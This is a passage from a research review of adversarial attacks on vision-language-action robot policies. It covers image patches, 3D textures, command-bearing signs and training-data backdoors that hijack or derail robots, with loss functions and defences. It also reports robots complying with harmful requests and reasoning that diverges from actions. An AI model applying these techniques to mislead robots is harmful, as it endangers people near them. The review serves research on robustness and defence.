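Here $s_i$ is the vision encoder's attention to square $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the square with the most attention counts three times as much as the square with the least. Minimising the loss makes the vectors differ from their clean versions, especially in the squares with high attention.

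An injection loss then makes the vectors inside the patch resemble an arm. It alternates between two targets every five steps. One is a set of text vectors for words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw". The other is $v_{\text{arm}}$, the average vector of the real arm, which Fu and colleagues isolate in the clean image with a segmentation model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = 1-\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\cos(p'_i,v_{\text{arm}})$$

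where $\Omega$ is the set of squares that the patch covers. The attack minimises the suppression loss plus 0.2 times whichever injection loss is active.

Fu and colleagues optimised a patch on the OpenVLA version for Spatial and tested it in simulation on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. UniVLA and CronusVLA represent actions differently from OpenVLA. The table shows their failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

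| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| random noise | 31.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| plain picture of an arm | 50.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| UADA, all positions | 97.2 | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.9 | 73.6 | 21.1 |

An unoptimised picture of an arm almost doubled OpenVLA's failure rate but affected the other two models little more than noise did, so looking like an arm to a person is not enough to disrupt every model. VLA-Hijack transferred well to UniVLA but only weakly to CronusVLA, which limits the claim that all VLAs share this weakness.

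The finished VLA-Hijack patches show jointed segments, metallic textures and gripper shapes, as expected from a loss that rewards arm-like features. The similar shapes in UADA patches are better evidence, because UADA's loss depends only on the action.

When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression loss, the attack lost nearly all its effect on UniVLA. They conclude that a false arm works only once the real one has disappeared from the features. This ablation is an intervention, but it doesn't isolate the arm. The loss gives more weight to whatever is prominent, including the target object, and gives every square a weight of at least one. Removing it therefore also removes a general attack on the image features.

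Wang, Li and Xu (2026) tested the idea independently in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, a paper on a defence that compares the arm's apparent position with its joint readings. Their feature plots show that UADA mostly changes the vectors near the patch, where it creates robot-like features. VLA-Hijack weakens the robot-like features at the real arm but also changes vectors across much of the image.

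Two of their experiments provide evidence other than plots. In one, they added a second, natural-looking robot arm to the picture. OpenVLA's success rates fell from 53–78% to 1–7%, and π0's fell from 85–95% to 25–61%. This strongly supports the idea that a false arm can mislead a policy, although a control with another object of the same size would show how much of the harm comes from the object being an arm. π0's success rates fell even though it receives joint readings, so receiving them does not guarantee that a policy uses them to resolve the conflict.

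In the other experiment, they optimised a UADA patch while penalising any change to the features of the real arm. As they raised the penalty, the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. They took this as evidence that UADA depends on disturbing those features. That is hard to reconcile with their own plots, in which UADA leaves most of the image outside the patch largely unchanged. Small changes at the arm may have a large effect, or a heavy penalty may have weakened the attack by constraining the optimisation too tightly.

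### Attention

In an attention layer, each word or action position collects information from the squares of the image. With $q$ as the vector that represents what the position is looking for and $k_i$ as the vector that square $i$ offers for comparison, the weight of square $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights sum to 1, so a patch whose squares score highly takes weight away from the bowl and the gripper.

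Xu and colleagues mapped the attention from three instruction words in OpenVLA's first and last layers. On clean images, attention from these words went to the arm and the relevant objects. A noise patch in the top-left corner changed this little, but with an EDPA patch there, attention concentrated on that corner. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured a similar shift in π0 on one task. The region where they placed their patch received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" without the patch and between 28% and 33% with it. If attention were spread evenly over the image, the region would receive 3.5%.

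Maps like these show where the network collected information, but not whether that information caused the failure. The attack in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) targets attention itself. Part of its loss rewards a patch when the positions that produce the action attend to it, averaged over the last three attention layers between action and image. A loss in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) similarly targets the words of the instruction that matter most for the action.

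A patch optimised only for attention raised OpenVLA's failure rate, as did one optimised only to disrupt the features and their match with the text. A patch that combined these aims raised it most. The combined patch made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 93.6% to 100% of attempts, depending on the suite, compared with 39.7% to 86.4% for EDPA. Attention is therefore a useful target, but the experiment cannot fully separate its effect from that of the features, because a patch can attract attention only by changing the vectors from which the network computes it.

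Zhang and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to keep its features and the policy's attention close to normal under attack. On Spatial, the retrained model failed in 17.0% of attempts with their patch in view. It failed in 87.5% when the retraining left out the attention term and in 54.4% when it used only that term, so restoring attention helped a great deal but was not enough on its own.

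While the robot was running, Wang, Li and Xu located the suspicious squares and blocked attention to them inside the vision encoders. Under UADA, OpenVLA's success rose from 0% to between 45% and 75% across the suites, close to its level without a patch. The harm therefore spreads from the patch's squares through attention. This doesn't prove that the patch works by monopolising attention, because blocking those squares also removes any false features they contain.

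### The first denoising step

π0 withstood EDPA much better than OpenVLA did, and a benchmark that Tae and Lee cite had likewise found flow-matching policies comparatively robust. Tae and Lee argue that earlier attacks overlooked the procedure by which these policies turn random noise into an action chunk. Their attack, DRIFT, targets the direction $v$ that the policy follows at each of the ten steps. With the steps numbered from 0 to 9, the loss for step $k$ is

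$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}\left\|v(A'_k,o')-v(A_k,o)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $o$ is the clean observation, $o'$ is the patched one, and $A_k$ and $A'_k$ are the partly formed chunks that the policy has produced from each at step $k$. Both runs start from the same noise, so at step 0 only the image differs. DRIFT maximizes $\mathcal{L}_0$ and does not use the other nine steps.

For π0, the patch measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, and lies over the gripper. Tae and Lee optimised it on 696 frames from Spatial in 500 updates, then pasted it into simulated runs from all four suites. They report the share of normally completed tasks that the patch breaks, which is not the same as the failure rate. A patch optimised against any single step from 0 to 5 broke nearly all tasks, and one optimised against any step from 6 to 9 broke almost none. Combining several early steps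 made the attack weaker than using the first alone (figures in per cent, averaged over three runs):

| Steps in the loss | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| first three | 73.8 | 59.4 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| first five | 72.3 | 67.0 | 95.3 | 84.1 | 79.7 |

The patch stays in view during all ten steps, whichever steps the attacker includes in the loss. The ablation therefore shows which target produces an effective patch, but it doesn't by itself show at which step the damage occurs.

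An early error can grow because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose the patch changes the first predicted direction by $e$. The chunk then moves off course by $d_1 = 0.1e$, since each step covers a tenth of the way. Even if every later step used a clean image, the error would develop as

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + 0.1\left[v(A_k+d_k,o)-v(A_k,o)\right]$$

If the policy predicts the same direction from the displaced chunk as before, the bracket is zero and the error stays constant. If the prediction turns further away, the error grows, and at 13% a step it would triple over the nine remaining steps. *FlowHijack* (2026), a backdoor attack that trains the policy on poisoned data, had already exploited this effect.

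Tae and Lee tested the growth directly by applying the patch at one step and using clean images at all the others. When they applied it early, the deviation in the predicted direction first shrank and then grew about threefold. The immediate disturbance was largest at steps 2 and 3, not at step 0. But an error at step 0 has the most steps left in which to grow, and attacking that step takes the least computation because the attacker needn't compute any earlier ones. The evidence that early steps in general are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that step 0 is unique.

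Adding steps weakens the attack because different steps require different changes to the same pixels. At each update, the attacker adds up the gradients of all the steps in the loss, and they partly cancel where they conflict. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35. At that angle, two gradients of length 1 add up to a gradient of length 1.14, compared with 2 if they pointed the same way. With all ten steps in the loss, the summed gradient was only 45% as long as the individual gradients' lengths added together.

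To check this explanation, Tae and Lee used PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. It raised the attack's success rate from 92% to 100% with three steps and from 77% to 100% with five, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% with ten. Conflicting gradients therefore explain the loss of strength well for three and five steps. With ten steps, either something else also weakens the attack or PCGrad removes too little of the conflict.

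The resulting failures look alike. In five runs that Tae and Lee traced, the attacked π0 policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps, while the unattacked policy closed it at about step 46, once it had reached the bowl. The attacked arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. Across all suites, the patch changed the actions by only 8.5% of the largest possible amount on average, though a moderate error is enough to cause failure if it closes the gripper too early.

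These results are evidence that flow matching does not protect a policy from patches. With the same optimisation budget, UADA broke 13.2% of π0's tasks and a larger EDPA patch broke 25.3%, while a random patch in the same place as DRIFT's broke 3.7%. On π0.5, with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, DRIFT broke 99.3%, UADA 30.5% and EDPA 1.5%. The comparison probably favours DRIFT somewhat, because the budget was 500 updates, a hundredth of what Xu and colleagues gave EDPA. UADA's results on π0.5 also varied widely between runs. On Spatial, its mean was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 over three runs, which implies that one patch broke nearly every task and the other two almost none. An attack on the finished action can evidently work against flow matching too, though less reliably.

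Some of π0.5's robustness is real, since attacking it took a patch four times as large as attacking π0 did. DRIFT also requires the target model's gradients, and a patch of that larger size, made for π0, broke only 8.9% of π0.5's tasks.

### Editing the internal signals

The most direct way to test a proposed mechanism is to alter the internal signal. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into separate features, to π0.5. They found a feature that switched on and off with a UADA patch, and reduced its contribution whenever a detector found a patch. On Long, with the patch appearing ten times per attempt, success rose only from 26.0% to 32.4%, against 54.4% with no patch. Perfect detection did no better, at 29.2%. The feature is a good marker of the patch, but most of the harm evidently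 reaches the robot's actions by other routes.

Replacing more of the signal can have a larger effect. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and, during another task, wrote it into the part of the policy that generates actions. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. They used no adversarial patches, but the same method could test the accounts above. Researchers could copy only the arm's features, or only the output of the attention layers, from a patched run into a clean one and see whether the robot fails in the same way. Tae and Lee's one-step injection comes closest to this, but they tracked the error within a single action chunk, not whether the robot went on to fail.

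## Why does a legitimate instruction not protect the robot?

In every attack described so far, the user's instruction stayed the same. "Put the bowl on the plate" is a harmless request, and a filter that screens requests for danger would be right to let it through. The robot can go wrong all the same, and the reason fits into four steps:

1. A VLA computes its action from the image and the instruction together, $a = f(x,\ell)$.
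2. The attacker changes the image from $x$ to $x'$ and leaves the instruction $\ell$ alone.
3. A check that reads only the instruction gets the same input whether or not the patch is in view, so it gives the same verdict.
4. For some altered images, the action $f(x',\ell)$ is harmful although $f(x,\ell)$ was not.

Steps 1 to 3 only describe the system and the attack, so the argument depends on step 4. OpenVLA's near-total failure under a patch already establishes a weak form of that step. Even a policy that interpreted every word correctly would need the image to find the bowl, and a pattern can prevent it from doing so. The stronger claim is that a pattern can make the robot carry out a different task from the one its user named. This requires the image to influence the robot's actions more than the words do.

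### How closely do VLAs follow their instructions?

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three VLAs on LIBERO with the instruction deleted. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| | none | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
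| π0 | normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| | none | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| | none | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

In Object, each task has its own scene, so a policy that has memorised the scenes hardly needs the instructions. In Goal, all the tasks share one scene, and a policy that always did the same task would score 10%. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar split. With every instruction replaced by a generic command such as "do something", a modified π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on Object but only 5.4% on Goal. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also saw almost no change on Object when they blanked OpenVLA-OFT's instructions. But they report a clear drop only on Long, where Fang and colleagues found a modest one, so the figures for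 the other suites are less certain.

Besides removing the instruction, Fang and colleagues tested instructions that conflicted with what the models had learned to do in a familiar scene, asking for a new, feasible task instead. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the learned task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%, and for π0 they were 9.6% and 45.0%. π0 rarely succeeds without an instruction, yet it still did the learned task far more often than the requested one, so a model can need an instruction to succeed and still not follow it.

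In one group of tasks, removing the object that the learned task involved doubled average success on the new instructions, from 20.0% to 40.0%. A familiar object in view evidently makes the robot less likely to do what its user asked, although a less cluttered scene may account for some of the gain.

Other results seem to conflict with this. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". On tasks from the last stage of its training, convoluted rewordings cut its success rate from 97% to 47%. On tasks outside that stage, wording made no measurable difference, with success rates of 52% for the standard instruction and 48% for the convoluted ones.

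This sensitivity probably arises because the exact words trigger a memorised behaviour and unfamiliar words fail to trigger it. It is not obedience either, since a policy that understood "hot plate" would have turned on the stove. In an extreme example from *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, a study of harmful requests by Karne and Balaji (2026), OpenVLA-OFT completed plain kitchen tasks in 19 of 20 attempts, but in none of 560 once the request included a reason, harmless or harmful.

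*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) measured how altered instructions change the movements that two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, predict on recorded scenes. For both models, the predicted movements changed a lot when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed, such as "left" for "right". They changed comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, although a policy that checked the instruction against the image should respond most to that change.

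Developers can give the words more weight. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then exaggerate the difference by a factor $\omega$:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, the action predicted without the instruction. This corrects a bias in the policy that appears in ordinary scenes. With a patch in view, the actions predicted with and without the instruction would both come from the altered image.

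All these tests used ordinary pictures, and mostly models trained on only a few tasks per scene, which can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. The results make it plausible that a patch could override an instruction, but a patch is not a familiar scene, so the claim needs a direct test.

### Policies that reason before they act

The most direct test so far concerns VLAs that produce an intermediate output, called chain-of-thought reasoning, before they compute an action. Developers add this step to help the policy with new tasks and to let people inspect its plan. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied three such models. GraspVLA outputs a box around the object to be grasped, along with a grasp pose. MolmoAct outputs a path across the image, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words. With $R$ as the reasoning, all three work in two stages:

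$$R \sim P(R \mid x,\ell), \qquad a \sim P(a \mid R, x,\ell)$$

The instruction can influence the action directly or through the reasoning. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues let the policy produce its reasoning from the full instruction, then masked the instruction while the policy computed the action. In a second experiment, they combined the reasoning for one task (such as "pick apple") with the instruction for another (such as "pick knife") and recorded which task the robot completed. They repeated the intervention at every step of a simulated run.

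| Model | Normal | Instruction masked | Mismatch: task in the reasoning | Mismatch: task in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 0 |
| MolmoAct | 50.4 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 16.3 |

GraspVLA acts on the box alone, probably because its instructions all have the form "pick up" plus a name, so the words add nothing once the box marks an object. GraspVLA still needs an instruction to produce the box, so the masking result does not mean that it can do without one.

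MolmoAct succeeded about two-thirds less often when its second stage did not receive the instruction. When the instruction and the reasoning described different tasks, it completed neither in at least 70% of attempts. Huang and colleagues also compared the shape of the robot's path with the normal paths for both tasks, on a scale from −1 (matching the instruction's task) to 1 (matching the reasoning's task). MolmoAct and InstructVLA both averaged about 0.05, while GraspVLA averaged 0.53, so only GraspVLA clearly followed its reasoning over the instruction.

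A fourth model, DeepThinkVLA, gives the instruction more weight. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped object names in the model's instruction, its written reasoning or both, on LIBERO's Goal suite. The model succeeded 97.3% of the time with both texts intact and 76.5% with wrong names only in the reasoning. When the instruction was wrong and the model generated its own wrong reasoning from it, success fell to 11.5%. Inserting the correct reasoning while keeping the wrong instruction raised success to 59.3%. The reasoning affects the movement, but here a wrong instruction did more damage than wrong reasoning.

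The effect also depends on the kind of task. Wrong reasoning lowered DeepThinkVLA's success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points on LIBERO's other suites, where the scene reveals more of the task. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected many of the same model's mistaken statements, such as a claim to be holding an object that it had not yet grasped, and task success barely changed. Corrections did change how a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, behaved, and reduced its collision rate on difficult drives by 30.4%. An attacker who controls the reasoning would therefore gain much control over some policies and little over others.

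### A patch that changes the task

Huang and colleagues' attack, TRAP, uses a patch on the table to replace the policy's reasoning with reasoning for another task. They assume the attacker has white-box access and knows roughly which objects will be present, but not where.

For a pair of tasks such as "pick orange" and "pick coke can", they first ran the unattacked policy on both and recorded its reasoning and actions. They then optimised a patch that, under the instruction "pick orange", makes the policy output the reasoning $R^{*}$ and the action $a^{*}$ recorded for the can:

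$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}} = -\sum_{t}\log P(r^{*}_{t} \mid r^{*}_{<t},\, x',\, \ell)$$

Here $r^{*}_{t}$ is the $t$-th token of the target reasoning, $r^{*}_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the action loss. A target token adds 4.6 to the loss when the policy gives it a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 once the patch has raised that probability to 90%. The instruction $\ell$ is the user's real one, so the optimisation adjusts the patch to counteract that exact instruction.

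The action loss depends on the model. For MolmoAct, which outputs action bins, it is the cross-entropy against the target bins. For GraspVLA and InstructVLA, it is the squared distance between the robot's path and the target path. Patches meant for printing have additional loss terms that make them look like ordinary pictures.

Huang and colleagues made one patch per task, using 25 arrangements of the objects, and tested it in simulation on those arrangements and 10 new ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task, which is a much stricter standard than counting any failure of the user's task. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

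| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| action loss only | 9.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| reasoning loss only | 49.5 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
| both losses (TRAP) | 48.1 | 33.7 | 75.8 |
| both losses, new arrangements | 48.0 | 31.6 | 75.2 |

These results establish the strong form of step 4 for three models in simulation. The user's instruction was intact, but the robot did something else that the attacker had chosen. MolmoAct completes only about half of its tasks without interference, so a hijack rate of 48% may be close to the highest an attack on it could reach.

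Attacking the reasoning worked better on GraspVLA and MolmoAct, but not on InstructVLA. The patch made InstructVLA write the attacker's subtask, but the arm often just repeated one movement. Adding the action loss raised the attack's success rate from 4.0% to 33.7%.

MolmoAct's result is harder to explain. When Huang and colleagues inserted another task's reasoning, MolmoAct carried out that task in only 12.9% of attempts, yet a patch optimised on the reasoning alone hijacked it in 49.5%. The hijacking tests used five of the ten tasks from the earlier experiment, which may explain part of the gap. The patch also stays in view while the policy computes its action, so it probably influences the action directly through the image as well as through the reasoning.

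The size of the patch mattered too. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, MolmoAct mostly did what the user had asked. At 2.6% the arm hardly moved, and with larger patches it increasingly pursued the attacker's task. Hiding a tenth of the patch's area at the centre cut the attack's success rate to 2.8% on MolmoAct, 20.0% on InstructVLA and zero on GraspVLA.

Rewording the instruction sometimes made the attack less successful. On the task where the attack worked best, a patch made for "pick orange" hijacked InstructVLA in 67.4% of attempts with the original wording but in 25.1% with paraphrases such as "grab the orange". For MolmoAct, the rate fell only from 72.0% to 70.6%.

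Huang and colleagues also tried to make a universal patch that would produce one fixed behaviour under many different instructions. When the instructions named objects in the scene, it succeeded in 0.7% of attempts on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. When the instructions were vague or named absent objects, the rates rose to 35.7%, 21.0% and 65.0%. A clear instruction about a visible object therefore helps protect against a patch that has to work for every request, but it helps much less when the attacker can guess the request and optimise the patch for it.

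### Harmful commands, readable signs and tampered models

A text filter can look for danger in the wording of a harmful command. Karne and Balaji gave π0.5 ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful reasons attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The robot completed 95% to 97% of them, as often as it did with harmless reasons. Three text filters flagged 92% to 98% of the requests that explicitly stated the harm, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. None of the filters flagged a plain task instruction, which is the only kind a robot facing an adversarial patch receives.

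Training robots to refuse harmful requests would not solve this problem, because the request itself is harmless. Robots also don't reliably refuse requests that are harmful. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), two models that had refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text refused none in their 201 trials on a real robot. A harmless request can also be dangerous without an attacker. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) gives the example of closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. In its simulated households, robots did the most harm when only the image showed the hazard.

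Readable text in the scene is closer to a patch, because it also arrives through the camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) place signs bearing commands in view of drones and vehicles whose vision-language model issues decisions as text. They need only query access to the model, and they search for the sign's wording, colour, font, size and position. The attack misled a simulated object-tracking drone in up to 95.5% of attempts and a real robotic vehicle in over 87%.

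A sign with a written instruction works because the model can read it. People can read it too, and a program could extract the text from the image and treat it as untrusted, but a TRAP patch contains no sentence to extract. The distinction between signs and patches is not perfectly sharp, because a sign's appearance can matter as well as its wording. The word "Proceed" misled a driving model in one colour scheme but not in another.

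Researchers from the security company VicOne demonstrated the same idea with a robot dog at the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, the Taiwanese technology outlet iThome reported in June 2026. They had trained the dog to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When they held a flyer with words about combat readiness in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. The flyer also hid the picture that normally produced the heart, which may explain part of the change.

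Li and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks, which act on a finished model, from backdoors, which an attacker plants during training so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In *BadVLA* (2025), tampered versions of OpenVLA succeeded in over 95% of attempts without the trigger, and the attack worked in over 95% when a small block of pixels appeared. An ordinary mug could also serve as the trigger. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes DropVLA, a backdoor that needs both a visual patch and particular words in the instruction, so a different wording could leave it inactive.

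A company can reduce the risk of backdoors by controlling its training data and model files, though it would have to be thorough, as *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) needs to poison only 1% of the data. These controls do not stop an adversarial patch, and an attacker can change the goal by optimising a new patch. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* combines the two techniques by optimising the texture of a three-dimensional trigger while keeping the policy fixed, which makes the poisoned data more effective.

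### Would it help to compare the action with the instruction?

Trinh and colleagues point out that instruction filters, confirmation prompts and refusals all work on the instruction, and none examines the policy's reasoning. A check that compares the instruction with what the policy is about to do uses more information, and step 3 of the argument does not apply to it.

Huang and colleagues built such checks for their three models. For GraspVLA, a separate object detector finds the object named in the instruction, and the check compares the object's position with the policy's box. For MolmoAct, the check tests whether the planned path fits the detected object. For InstructVLA, a small text model compares the subtask's meaning with the instruction's. The checks caught 87% to 93% of attacks and took between 3 and 202 milliseconds. They also raised false alarms in 13% to 23% of harmless cases,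 which would often interrupt a working robot. GPT-5 did better on InstructVLA's written subtasks, catching every attack with about 5% false alarms, but it was much slower.

The object detector is exposed to the same patch as the policy. Huang and colleagues had not optimised their patches to deceive the detector, but an attacker who knew about the check could try to deceive both the detector and the policy. The policy's written reasoning is also only an indirect indication of how the robot will move. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a changed image can alter a policy's action while its written reasoning stays word for word the same, so a check has to examine the action itself.

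Comparing a robot's movement with its instruction is harder than comparing two texts. An arm's first few centimetres of travel look much the same whether it is heading for a carrot or for the knife beside it, and a late alarm may leave little time to stop. Some failures also don't show up as a wrong goal. The π0 policy that Tae and Lee attacked closed its gripper long before it reached the bowl, which a check based only on the object the arm was approaching could miss. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, because π0.5 often does the familiar task instead of the requested one even without a patch. Stopping the robot would be sensible in both cases, but the operator could not tell from the alarm whether to look for a patch or retrain the policy.

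## How do textures on objects differ from flat patches?

Most of the patches described so far were pixels pasted into the camera image. A pasted patch keeps its shape and stays in view however the arm moves, but a printed one changes shape with the viewpoint and can disappear behind the gripper. An adversarial texture avoids part of this problem because it covers the object the robot has to handle.

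### Perspective and hiding

A square patch lying on a table looks square only from directly above. From a camera 30 degrees above the tabletop, it looks about half as deep as it is wide, and at twice the distance it fills about a quarter as many pixels. The gripper can block the patch, and the patch can move out of a wrist camera's view when the arm carries a bowl across the table.

Perspective also distorts a texture on the bowl, and no camera sees all of it at once. But the texture moves with the bowl, so the policy's view of the bowl always includes some of the pattern. After the gripper lifts the bowl, the part of the pattern that the fingers don't cover stays close to the wrist camera.

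An experiment with an adversarial tablecloth suggests that a pattern does much more harm when it appears in both cameras' views. *RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO's Object suite and controlled which camera's images showed the patterned cloth and which showed a plain one. The robot succeeded in 98% of attempts with the plain cloth in both views, 88% with the pattern only in the main view, 75% with it only in the wrist view, and 34% with it in both. The combined loss of 64 percentage points is almost twice the sum of the separate losses, so one clean view evidently helps the policy a good deal. The pattern may have had a larger effect in the wrist view because the cloth filled about 34% of that image and 12% of the main one.

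### A gradient from the action to the surface colour

To improve a texture, an attacker needs to know how each surface colour affects the loss. With $T$ as the colours, $O$ as the camera image, $a$ as the action and $\mathcal{L}$ as the loss, the chain rule splits this into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\;\frac{\partial a}{\partial O}\;\frac{\partial O}{\partial T}$$

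White-box access to the policy gives the attacker the first two. The third is easy for a pasted patch, because its pixels go straight into the image. For a texture, it depends on the renderer, the program that draws the scene. MuJoCo, the simulator behind LIBERO, returns only the finished picture. Changing one colour value at a time and redrawing the scene would take almost 200,000 pictures for a single update, because a texture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 such values.

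A differentiable renderer draws an image of an object and also computes how each pixel depends on the object's surface colours. It treats the object as a mesh of triangles and gives each pixel a blend of the colours at the corners of its triangle, for example $0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.2c_3$ before shading. The derivative with respect to $c_1$ is 0.5, so half of that pixel's gradient passes to the first corner's colour.

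In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) had already used such a renderer to put textures on furniture and other objects in simulated houses, where an agent walked around and answered questions. The agent's accuracy on the shortest tasks fell from 50.23% to 6.17%, though the textures had less effect in the simulator's original renderer.

Chen and colleagues brought the idea to VLAs with Tex3D. They keep MuJoCo for the physics and the background, and use Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer from Nvidia, for the attacked object:

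1. MuJoCo draws the whole scene and supplies a mask that marks the object's pixels.
2. Nvdiffrast draws the object with its current texture.
3. The program uses the mask to paste the object into the scene, as it would a patch, and gives the result to the policy with the original instruction.
4. The gradient passes from the action back through Nvdiffrast to the texture. The updated texture then goes onto the object in MuJoCo for the next simulation step.

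The two renderers have to agree on where the object is and how the light falls on it. For each corner point $v$ of the mesh, Nvdiffrast computes a position in the image from

$$v' = P\,V\,M\,v$$

where $M$ places the object in the scene, $V$ converts the scene to the camera's viewpoint and $P$ applies perspective. Chen and colleagues copy these matrices from MuJoCo at every step, along with the strength of the ambient and diffuse light and the object's reflectance.

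The complete method made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of attempts, compared with 76.8% without the lighting alignment and 65.8% without the geometric alignment. Drawing the entire scene in Nvdiffrast was slightly less effective, at 84.6%, and took about 24.8 seconds per update instead of 7.2.

The second renderer does little harm by itself. When Chen and colleagues used it to draw objects with their normal colours, OpenVLA's failure rate rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. But small differences between renderers can still mislead the optimisation. Liu, Li and colleagues drew a plain cloth with both MuJoCo and a differentiable renderer, and OpenVLA-OFT's internal features differed by 16% on average between the two. An attack that compares a patterned cloth from one renderer with a plain cloth from the other therefore counts differences between the renderers as effects of the pattern. When they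 drew both cloths with the differentiable renderer, the finished pattern lowered π0.5's success by 43.8 percentage points relative to a plain cloth, compared with 31.3 when they mixed renderers.

### The grasp and other decisive moments

A texture has to work over hundreds of steps, but an error while the arm is closing on a bowl probably does more damage than one while it is resting. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to frames in which the robot's behaviour seems to change. They pass every frame through a separate, pretrained vision encoder and measure how quickly its output $f_t$ changes, and how abruptly that speed changes:

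$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\|_2, \qquad \alpha_t = |v_t - v_{t-1}|$$

After rescaling both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 over the run, they take the larger one as the frame's score $s_t$ and convert it into a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(s_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(s_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At $\tau = 0.5$, for example, a frame with a score of 1 would count about 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 0.

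The untargeted attack then looks for the texture that maximises

$$\sum_t w_t\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\pi(O_{t,m},\ell)-a^{*}_{t,m}\right\|_2$$

$M$ is now the number of sampled viewpoints, $\pi(O_{t,m},\ell)$ is the policy's action with the texture in view, and $a^{*}_{t,m}$ is its action when the object looks normal. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tex3D uses visual features as a stand-in for the action when it attacks π0 and π0.5.

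In one sample run, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while the arm was reaching, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 during the transfer and 0.20 when the robot put the object down. (The formula makes all the weights in a run add up to 1, but these five alone add up to 1.99, so the published values are presumably on a different scale.) The score measures visual change rather than importance, so a quick sweep through empty air could also score highly. Even so, these weights worked better than the alternatives. OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of attempts with them, 82.1% with equal weights and 73.7% with random ones.

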